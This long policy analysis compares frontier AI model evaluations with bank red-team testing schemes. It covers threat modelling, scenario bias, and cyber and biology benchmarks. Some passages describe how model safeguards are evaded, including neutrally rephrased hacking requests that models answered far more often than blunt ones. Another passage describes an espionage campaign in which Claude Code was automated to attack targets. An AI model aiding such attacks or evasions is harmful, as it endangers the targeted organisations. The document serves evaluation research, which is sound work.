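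The leg-up carries over fairly well to AI models. Evaluators who switch off a model's safeguards also skip a barrier to see what lies behind it, without measuring how many attackers would get that far. According to Buuri, testers often make the mistake of treating the project as a test of their own skill and accepting help too late. Similarly, an evaluator who spent most of the available time trying to get past a model's refusals would learn little about what the model could do without them.

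A bank can list its critical functions, which gives the scenario writers a starting point, but there is no such list for a general-purpose model, which can write software, explain chemistry and draft a letter to a helpdesk. Somebody has to choose which harm to worry about before an intelligence provider can begin, and that choice can be biased in the same way as the choice of scenario.

Tailoring each test also makes results harder to compare, which matters more for models than for banks. A TIBER-EU test does not rank banks against each other, so it can be different every time. Model evaluators, however, often want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. AISI could show that GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol because both had attacked the same simulated network. If a provider wrote a new scenario for each model, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from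 a better model or an easier scenario.

The ECB stresses on its *What is TIBER-EU?* page that a TIBER-EU test is meant for learning and has no pass mark. Hielkema and Kleijmeer recall concerns when the Dutch central bank started its scheme that institutions would avoid a "daring" test if the findings could lead straight to supervisory measures. The central bank therefore kept supervisors out of the testing itself, although they later saw a summary and the plan for repairs.

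Evaluations of frontier models can have larger consequences than the financial tests. They can move a model into a higher risk category, as happened with OpenAI's Astra, and affect the safeguards it needs. A developer has at least as much reason as a bank to prefer an easy test, which strengthens the case for letting someone else choose the scenario. For the same reason, the openness the Dutch scheme relied on may be harder to get, even though an outside provider would need the developer's help to understand the model.

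### Where the comparison is closest, and where it breaks down

The comparison works best for tests of safeguards against misuse, where the developer is defending against an outsider who wants dangerous help from the model. The developer tries to detect such requests and respond, as Anthropic does with the safeguards on Fable 5. People try to get around these defences all the time, so a threat intelligence provider has real behaviour to study, and the developer can repair the weaknesses that testers find. If the staff who monitor accounts don't know about the test, it also shows whether they notice a suspicious user.

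Sinn's lesson about detection also applies to AI models. A safeguard that flags a harmful request achieves little if the user can reword it or open another account and get the answer anyway.

Even so, a safeguard test usually stops earlier than a bank test, in which testers follow the attack all the way to the flag. Safeguard testers have succeeded once they obtain the harmful answer, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could do anything with it.

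Threat intelligence can also help when a model would assist with a familiar kind of attack. In the Bank of England's 2025 report, the NCSC describes Scattered Spider, a criminal group that has persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords. It also warns that AI makes deceptive messages harder to recognise. Scattered Spider's members are native English speakers, so a model that writes fluent English would help them little. It could be much more useful to a group with the same plan but poor English. An evaluator who knew only that criminals deceive helpdesks would miss this difference.

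The comparison is weakest for capabilities that no attacker has yet had. Before April 2026, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company, so no provider could have studied criminals who had such a model. A provider could still describe which groups had the motive, money and patience for an attack, but would have to guess how they would use the model. TIBER-EU allows one scenario without precedent per test, as an exception, but in an evaluation of a new capability, every scenario may be unprecedented.

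Waiting for better evidence is also riskier for a developer than for a bank. A bank can learn from an attack on another bank and test itself against the same method, but the first good evidence of how attackers use a new model may come from harm the model has already helped cause.

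## Who decides today what frontier model evaluations test

The company that builds a frontier model normally chooses which harms to test for, describes the possible attackers, sets the level of ability that would count as dangerous, and runs most of the tests. Outsiders advise at several points, and some run their own tests, but nobody does the job that a threat intelligence provider does for a bank.

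A developer's choices start in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. These policies spread among large developers after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by April 2026 Zhang counted twelve developers with one. They consist largely of promises to apply certain safeguards or hold a model back if its abilities cross a threshold.

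### From policy to test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out criteria for which harms to track. The harm must be plausible, severe, not possible in the same way with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability behind the harm. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

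The measurability criterion makes sense for a testing programme, but it can exclude a serious harm because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI then treats the harm as a research topic and does not have to measure it before each major release. Similarly, a difficult scenario can be dropped from a bank test because it is not feasible to run.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their operators, and one for automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, although an industry list from February still showed a cyber threshold for the company. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills and restricts access to Mythos partly because of those skills, so the omission may matter little in practice, but it shows how freely a developer can change which risks its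 thresholds cover.

The next step is the threat model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. Google relies on its own lists of risks, its own experts and relevant outside research for information about the paths.

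Some thresholds describe the attacker fairly clearly. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace an expert the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". It adds in a footnote to the policy that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real attackers, but the footnote cites no evidence for what a realistic team looks like.

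Cyber thresholds are vaguer about the attacker. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do and how well protected the target is. Google's threshold mentions only "high impact cyber attacks" and the scale of the expected harm. A tester designing an evaluation from either would still need to decide who the attacker is.

The developer then picks the tests. Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations to test the scenarios from its own threat modelling, and tries to give the model the tools an attacker in those scenarios would probably build. Anthropic's in-house Frontier Red Team stress-tests its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the cyber evaluations that inform the company's decision about the Critical threshold from others that are merely "informational", so OpenAI also chooses which results count.

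| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat models | In-house experts, who draft the risk assessment | Company staff; an internal Safety Advisory Group approves them | In-house threat modelling |
| What outsiders contribute | Usually comments on the draft risk assessment | Feedback "where appropriate" from academics, experts, industry bodies and government | Involvement "where appropriate", including by governments |
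| Who judges the result | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An "appropriate governance function", which the policy does not name |

Anthropic goes furthest in planning for outside criticism. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its policy says independent reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must see a nearly complete version of the report. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, must approve the choice of reviewers and can demand a review. Unless the Trust demands one, a review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has cut important information from the public report.

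A reviewer could object that Anthropic had assumed the wrong attacker, but only after the tests were over. The research organisation GovAI takes a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes Anthropic's reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the usual order of events. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of unnamed experts. It then promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification after further evaluations.

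This case also counts against the simplest version of the worry about developers, that one who controls the scenario will always pick an easy one. OpenAI chose the tests, and the results meant it had to pause some of its own work on the model. However, Astra was so capable that many different scenarios would probably have produced alarming results. The choice of attacker matters more for a model near a threshold.

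All three companies use evidence about real attackers, but mostly at a later stage. Anthropic lists threat intelligence among its tools for tracking jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Google considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models when it decides how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI monitors threats after release to see whether it needs more protection. Google DeepMind has also studied the steps of real cyberattacks to guide its testing, but none of the three policies requires a scenario to be based on threat intelligence.

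### How the policies describe attackers

Zhang surveyed the twelve developers' policies as they stood on 21 April 2026 and copied out every passage that describes the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Magic's 2024 policy has the most detailed description of an attacker, a malicious person with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Magic asks whether this person would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could set a budget and a timetable from this description. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker.

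Other policies use similar terms, but some explain them more than others. Amazon's example of a "moderately skilled" cyber attacker is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Microsoft refers to "low-skilled" and "low-to-medium skilled" cyber attackers without explaining the difference. For weapons, however, the same Microsoft policy defines an expert as someone with a PhD-level education in a related field.

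The vagueness matters because several companies promise realistic evaluations in these policies. Microsoft wants to judge what a model can do with the resources attackers would have, and OpenAI wants its elicitation to approximate the upper end of what attackers would achieve. As Zhang points out, nobody can check such a promise without knowing who the attacker is. An evaluator might count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts, or once in a hundred. Which threshold is more realistic depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

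A survey of published policies can miss detailed profiles that developers keep private, perhaps for good reasons. It also can't show whether a precise profile is well founded. Magic's choice of an undergraduate, for example, could be based on careful research or a quick guess. The survey uses Google's policy from September 2025, although Google had published a new version four days before the cut-off. The new version still refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

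Zhang is most concerned about developers that let anyone download their models, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. Major developers of this kind, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of attackers. Zhang proposes that evaluators record their assumptions about the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

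One part of the assessment covers how developers identify risks, including how they model the route from a risk to harm. The median score was only 16%, and a developer that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored only 47%. Most developers scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. They tended to stick to fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, which leaves any harm outside those categories without a threat model.

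The percentages deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored written commitments and could not see what the companies did. They took their scoring criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on this study. Anthropic, the top scorer, has since rewritten its policy. Still, the result agrees with Zhang's on the main point, that an outsider cannot learn from most of these documents exactly what the developer fears.

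### The industry's account of cyber threat modelling

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how a company can get from a general fear of cyberattacks to a specific test. Several members have made this kind of threat modelling part of their risk management.

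The company usually starts with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. To identify them, it can study past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that caused damage around the world in 2017, or survey experts and hold workshops. It then writes detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The company should also state its assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and resources.

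The company can divide an attack into stages using a "kill chain", a standard sequence that runs from studying the target to achieving the final aim. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks, helps fill in each stage. The company then looks for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back today and that an AI model might make much easier. For example, if most criminals fail because they can't write an exploit, the evaluation should focus on whether the model can write one.

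The Forum recommends that companies draw on real evidence, such as Mandiant's annual report on the intrusions it investigates, and update their threat models as new intelligence arrives. But the company itself selects the evidence and writes the scenarios. The Forum suggests consulting specialists but does not propose that anyone else own the scenarios.

CBEST works in the opposite direction, from the attackers who could reasonably be expected to target a firm to what they would do. Starting with the damage makes sense for extreme risks, since the worst attack may have no precedent. But the company then has to find an attacker to fit the outcome, and it may settle for one that only sounds plausible.

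The link between the scenario and the test is also fairly loose. The Forum advises companies to "consider" matching each threat model to particular evaluations. Its example compares the feasibility of a threat with the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. A company could write an excellent scenario about a criminal gang and then run a test that involves no criminal, victim or attack. The score may still be informative, because programming skill helps with hacking, but most of the work on the scenario would have been wasted.

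The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a gap in its members' policies. The policies focus on whether a model could turn unskilled people into capable attackers or attack without human help. They generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Neither reason would reassure a bank, because CBEST tests routinely simulate attacks by a hostile state.

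The Forum also found little agreement on what counts as good security practice, even though several thresholds refer to "hardened" or well-protected targets. This helps explain why Irregular and AISI reached such different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain standards.

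The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Besides testing the model with their own staff, they must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code therefore leaves developers to write the scenarios even when outsiders test the model.

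OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the European code and a Californian law on frontier AI, and kept its older policy alongside it. The new document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older policy's threshold is thousands of deaths. The new document also adds two areas of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

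Legal requirements can therefore widen the list of harms a developer has to consider, but this doesn't necessarily lead to more tests. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than evaluations before release. It also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, which sounds less firm than the code.

The legal version describes cyber attackers slightly better. The High threshold in the older policy is about removing the bottlenecks that limit cyber operations. The matching tier in the new document specifies that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". This is much less than a profile of an attacker, but it would rule out a test that assumed the resources of a large state.

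According to Stelling and colleagues, California law instead requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they break them. This may stop a company from quietly dropping a test it promised, but it does nothing if the company promised the wrong test, and it could encourage companies to promise less.

### Where outsiders shape the tests

Outsiders have the most influence when they build their own evaluations. AISI chooses its own priorities, focusing on the greatest potential harms and on areas where a government has special expertise. It then maps possible routes to harm and designs tests around them. If the attacker is a beginner, for instance, AISI suggests using prompts from recorded conversations between real beginners and an AI system, so that the test does not assume the attacker asks questions as an expert would.

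As a state body, AISI can also use information that a company may never see. It notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. This access makes AISI more like a threat intelligence provider than any developer is. But AISI also runs the tests, and its public account of its methods describes no rule separating the scenario writers from the testers.

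Using contractors partly separates the people who build the target from the people who test the model. For Zero Energy, SpecterOps helped to build the simulated company and the NCSC helped to review its security, while AISI ran the models against it. But SpecterOps and the NCSC worked mainly on the victim's network, and nothing published about Zero Energy suggests that either decided which real attacker the model should represent.

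The author and the tester of a public benchmark are often completely separate. Zhang describes a virology test of 322 questions about laboratory work, written by specialists with PhDs, that any developer can run. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine cyber benchmarks that its members have cited. A developer that uses someone else's benchmark cannot tailor the questions to its own testers' habits. But benchmark authors usually want to measure a skill and have no particular attacker in mind, so separating them from the testers does little to make the scenario more realistic.

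Outside evaluators may also test for something other than misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI also examined how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. These tests are important, but they concern harm the model itself might cause, so evidence about human attackers would be of limited use.

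Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which a developer cannot write the scenario alone. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and it plans to work with national security officials on how to assess the risk. An agency with the right knowledge could both write the scenario and run the test, as AISI does. It could also write the scenario and leave the testing to the company, but then it would have to decide how much of its knowledge to share with the company's testers. OpenAI has not said which arrangement it would use, either for nuclear risks or for the government testing of Astra that it promised in August.

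## Scenario bias: how far evaluations match what attackers do

Scenario bias is a systematic difference between the scenarios that evaluators test and the attacks that matter. An evaluator may have a sensible practical reason for choosing each task and still end up with a set that looks little like real attacks. The bias can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

### How practical choices produce the bias

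One constraint is scoring. A computer can check whether a model has found a hidden flag, but it can't easily judge whether the model picked a good victim. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) ran into this problem even in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, which they wrote to criticise other evaluations as unrealistic.

The two Cisco researchers wrote 100 requests of the kind a working hacker might send to a chatbot. Of these, 23 dealt with avoiding detection and three with studying the target, but none dealt with breaking into a network or moving from one machine to another inside it. The researchers concede that they covered only techniques for which they could write a detailed request and have a computer check the answer. They say the gaps also arose because some steps depend so heavily on the particular target that it is hard to ask about them in isolation.

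Evaluators also reuse tasks from earlier tests. Human hacking competitions had many puzzles with known answers, which researchers adapted for AI models. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), early benchmarks relied mainly on these isolated puzzles, which may systematically overestimate how well a model would do in a real attack. Later benchmarks used publicly documented software flaws, which are more realistic, but the model still receives one prepackaged flaw at a time and doesn't have to find several and combine them.

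Ho and Berg (2025) suggest in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the same thing happens in biology, because reusing a test is easier than inventing one. They also give a better reason for reuse, that a familiar test lets people compare a new model with older ones.

Builders probably also favour the attacks they know best. But there is little published evidence on this, and the effect would be hard to isolate because the tasks specialists know best are often also the easiest to score.

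Most tests cover only a small part of an attack. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio, which builds biology tests, explained that each test aims to measure a single capability. That makes the result easier to interpret, but an attacker needs several capabilities in sequence. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that separate tests measure what a model knows, whether it refuses and how harmful its answers are, and that each covers only one step towards misuse. Researchers run these tests on different models and scales, so nobody can combine the results into a picture of the whole path.

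A model can also get stuck in a test at a step that a human attacker would easily handle for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as one reason why cyber evaluations may understate the danger.

### A test built from evidence about attackers

A team at Google DeepMind tried to avoid these problems by starting with what attackers do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued these attempts, which came from more than 20 countries. The team also used records of real intrusions from Mandiant, which Google owns, and a public list of major cyber incidents.

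They chose seven types of attack chain (another name for a kill chain) from this material: phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks, interception of communications, attacks on previously unknown flaws, and two common attacks on websites. They favoured types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI.

To find the bottlenecks, they then asked ten Google security experts about 13 famous attacks, besides studying Mandiant's records. The experts estimated how many days and how much money each phase would take a Google specialist of medium skill working without AI. The team called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total.

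Preparing the tools for an attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took up about 36% of the estimated cost on average. Studying the target was a bottleneck in seven and took up about 19%. Exploiting a flaw, the skill that hacking puzzles mostly test, was a bottleneck in only four and took up about 10%.

These estimates are also biased. The team picked the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so the estimates are a poor guide to ordinary crime. A criminal gang may also struggle with different steps than a Google specialist would.

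The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from the library of an outside company, Pattern Labs. The company had kept them private, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11 of the 50.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check ("strawman") | 2 | 2 | 100% |
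| Easy | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Hard | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| All | 50 | 11 | 22% |

The overall score of 22% depends heavily on how many challenges the set contained at each level. With equal numbers at each level and the same success rates, the model would have scored 43%. Without the ten simplest challenges, it would have scored 12.5%.

The type of skill matters as well. The model solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and identification, 30% of those about writing malicious software, 11% of those about gathering information, and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. At these rates, a set of 40 exploitation challenges and ten about avoiding detection would have produced a score of about 13%. The reverse mix would have produced 33%. (The challenges about avoiding detection may simply have been easier. The team suggests another explanation, that they required fewer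 long sequences of perfectly typed commands.)

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations focus heavily on exploitation and too little on studying the target, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system. If they are right, the usual tests would have understated this model's ability in some other parts of an attack. But they did not count how many tasks in other benchmarks cover each phase, so the claim rests on their knowledge of the field. Their own results also support it unevenly. The model did comparatively well at avoiding detection but solved only about one in nine information-gathering challenges.

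Although the team started from threat intelligence, they had to choose from challenges that Pattern Labs had already built. They list deceptive messages first among the seven attack types, yet none of the three kinds of challenge they describe involves deceiving a person. The exploitation challenges also appear to have been the largest group, because the published success rates fit a total of 11 successes in 50 challenges if 16 tested exploitation, 15 avoiding detection, ten malicious software and nine information gathering.

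The study supports basing evaluations on threat intelligence, because the intelligence led the team to phases they might otherwise have neglected. It provides much less evidence on whether the intelligence should come from an independent source. Google supplied the intelligence, the experts and the model, while an outsider supplied the tasks. CBEST and TIBER-EU do almost the opposite, since they always get the intelligence from outside. The team also didn't run a second set of challenges chosen without intelligence, which would have shown how much difference the intelligence made.

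The model's score is now badly out of date. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models consistently failed the company's expert-designed challenges for a period, then improved substantially. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025.

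Scenario bias also shows up differently in the results as models improve. The mix of tasks has a large effect on a model's score when it solves a fifth of them, but hardly matters when it solves nearly all of them. The bias then lies in what the task set leaves out.

### Whether ability is the right thing to measure

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a test of ability, even with better-chosen tasks, is only one part of a risk assessment. An assessor also needs to estimate how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many people at once, requires little skill or helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, and on whether it allows new kinds of attack or new kinds of attacker.

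Their main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre did not record a notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models write fluent messages cheaply. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. The numbers stayed roughly stable after that. If losing free domains hurt phishers more than language models helped them, then the difficulty of writing messages was probably not what had limited phishing.

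The researchers also cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's messages are would measure something these scammers don't want.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they look because they count attacks, which would not show whether the messages had become more successful or more carefully targeted. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may also have been adopting the technology gradually.

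Their experiment with the 100 requests found a clearer mismatch. Standard tests of a model's safeguards often use blunt requests for help with a crime, such as breaking into someone's online accounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 8% of the hacking requests in one such test, HarmBench, but with 93% of the researchers' own requests, which were neutral technical questions that did not mention a crime. The rates were 13% and 99% for GPT-4, and 34% and 90% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer that relied on the blunt requests would have thought its safeguards worked well, although an attacker who phrased requests neutrally would rarely have met a refusal.

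The models weren't necessarily wrong to answer, since many of the neutral questions could just as well have come from a system administrator, and the three models answered only 33% to 55% of them correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the overall risk from this kind of help to be moderate, because it mostly sped up familiar work for people who already had some skill.

Evidence of later misuse fits their view of phishing better than their view of attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only users whom the company caught and could describe in enough detail. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, and the most and least dangerous users relied on AI for targeted phishing about equally often. Meanwhile,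 attackers increasingly used the model for work inside networks they had already entered, a change that an evaluator focused on fluent emails would have missed.

The typical attacker soon moved beyond asking a chatbot routine questions. In the Anthropic data, 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, an agent that can write and run code by itself. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within the year, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

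The most serious case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers built software around Claude Code so it could carry out many stages of the operation without waiting for instructions. They broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Tests of autonomous hacking resembled this campaign more closely than the single questions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had considered more realistic.

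They had anticipated the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so it may be better to test many of them as an early warning. They replied that researchers have limited time and must set priorities, and warned that models might soon automate larger parts of an attack. The espionage campaign strengthens the case for broad testing, because evidence about what attackers were doing in early 2025 would have pointed evaluators towards the wrong kind of test.

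### Whether biology tests measure the danger of biological weapons

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biology evaluations. Anthropic had just strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. Ho and Berg wanted to know whether the companies' tests could support such a judgement.

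They found that automatically marked questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages come from small numbers, since Anthropic reported ten evaluations for its latest model and OpenAI four. Meta gave almost no detail about its evaluations, and xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they had run any biology evaluations on their models.

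The most popular public tests differed a lot in how closely they resembled an attacker's work. Ho and Berg thought most highly of a test of practical virology problems, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, even with internet access. They were less impressed by a part of LAB-Bench in which the model must find artificial mistakes added to published laboratory instructions, because a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another test resembled a science quiz, perhaps because its designers mainly wanted to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models.

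Models were already close to perfect scores on most of the public tests, which made the tests less useful just as the models became more worrying. Ho and Berg explain that a low score is reassuring because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help much with the real task, but a high score is ambiguous because the real task may be far harder.

The private tests were harder to judge. For example, Anthropic had set a threshold for one trial at five times the score that people achieved with the internet alone, which was 25%. The threshold therefore seemed to require 125%. This may make sense if the scale goes above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scale. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to keep some details secret for safety, but they doubt that this explains all the gaps, because publishing the range of possible scores would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

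They also found that the evaluations did not fully test two physical obstacles that sceptics consider decisive: skills learned only by working in a laboratory, and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overrate the first and note that many people already have access to suitable equipment, but a written test can't settle either question.

They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but did not rule it out. They thought Anthropic was largely right to take precautions under that uncertainty. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had been more sceptical, arguing that policymakers should not rely on tests that lack a sound theoretical basis or rigorous methods. It called for more precise threat models and more realistic experiments.

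The hands-on laboratory trial that CSIS describes has since filled part of this gap. Such trials can still mislead, as Ho and Berg warned beforehand. Organisers who provide the equipment remove an obstacle that might stop an attacker, and a short trial may miss what a more determined person could achieve over a longer period.

### What newer evaluations have changed

Cyber evaluations have changed most visibly by covering longer stretches of an attack. The AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The simulation showed where in the attack the model tended to stop, which a single hacking puzzle could not have done.

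The attack was still easier than a real one, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model could score well with methods that would get a real intruder caught. Even Zero Energy has no security team. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded there in all 12 attempts, so this range could not distinguish it from an even stronger model.

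Adding defences can change the result completely. The *Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes one newer benchmark in which every model scored zero on tasks that required getting past a web firewall, a type of obstacle that competition puzzles leave out. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that relevant tests will now probably need active human defenders, and that the result would then depend on how good those defenders are. Evaluators would have to choose a realistic defender as well as a realistic attacker.

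Researchers have also begun to test the phases that Google DeepMind's team considered neglected. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *CyberPersistBench* that most benchmarks stop once the model has broken in, even though a real intruder can lose access when a machine restarts. Their 203 tasks begin after the break-in and test whether the model can keep its access. Models succeeded on 27.6% to 44.8% of the tasks, depending partly on the software around the model. On tasks with security controls switched on, success fell to between 5.5% and 13.3%.

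Someone who saw only the results from the undefended tasks would therefore have overestimated these models considerably. The scoring problem also persists in this benchmark, because Chen and colleagues chose methods that mattered in real attacks, but only those whose outcomes a computer could reliably verify.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* comes closest to the way a threat intelligence provider works. The company, which supplied Google DeepMind's 50 challenges when it was called Pattern Labs, studies real incidents to identify the attackers' decisions and constraints, then builds new simulated organisations in which a model faces similar choices. In some, the model must also deal with simulated employees, who vary in how easily they are fooled.

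Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a real organisation and its defenders. It also keeps the scenarios private to keep models from learning them in training, so outsiders can't check how closely the scenarios match the original incidents. Irregular is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it both interprets the incidents and builds the tests. Any preference it has for certain kinds of attack could affect both steps.

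More realistic tests may not stay useful for long. Stanford University's AI Index warned in 2026 that models were taking just months to master tests that designers had expected to stay difficult for years, according to The Next Web (2026). A builder who expects a test to last only a few months has less reason to spend a long time making it realistic.

### Whether anyone has measured the mismatch

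No published study compares the full range of current evaluations with what attackers do. The existing studies each cover part of the question.

CREST, a British research centre on security threats (not the CREST that oversees accreditation for CBEST), reports that 85.6% of generative AI evaluations focus on what the model can do, 5.3% on how people interact with it, and 9.1% on its effects on wider systems. This suggests that evaluators pay little attention to the attacker. But the figures cover AI safety evaluations in general, and CREST does not explain the counting method.

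*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audited tests for attacks on language models themselves. It found no standard test for at least 18 of 24 attack categories and suggests that test designers tend to choose the most visible attacks. An audit like this compares tests with a list of possible attacks, which may include some that nobody attempts.

In Anthropic's study, Guru and colleagues used the ATT&CK catalogue to sort 13,873 observations of malicious activity, but did not compare them with any evaluation. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had sorted their 100 requests by the same catalogue, so this one test can be roughly compared with the observed activity.

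Avoiding detection is the largest category in both sets, but they differ on preparing tools for an attack. In Anthropic's data, 69% of users sought help developing such tools, while none of the 100 requests was classified as preparation, although some asked for help debugging malicious code. Sixteen of the requests were about gaining higher access rights, which made up only 2.4% of the recorded activity. So even researchers who set out to write realistic tasks produced a noticeably different mix from the one Anthropic later observed. However, this comparison covers only one small test and one company's users, and it is not evidence about the evaluations that developers run in private.

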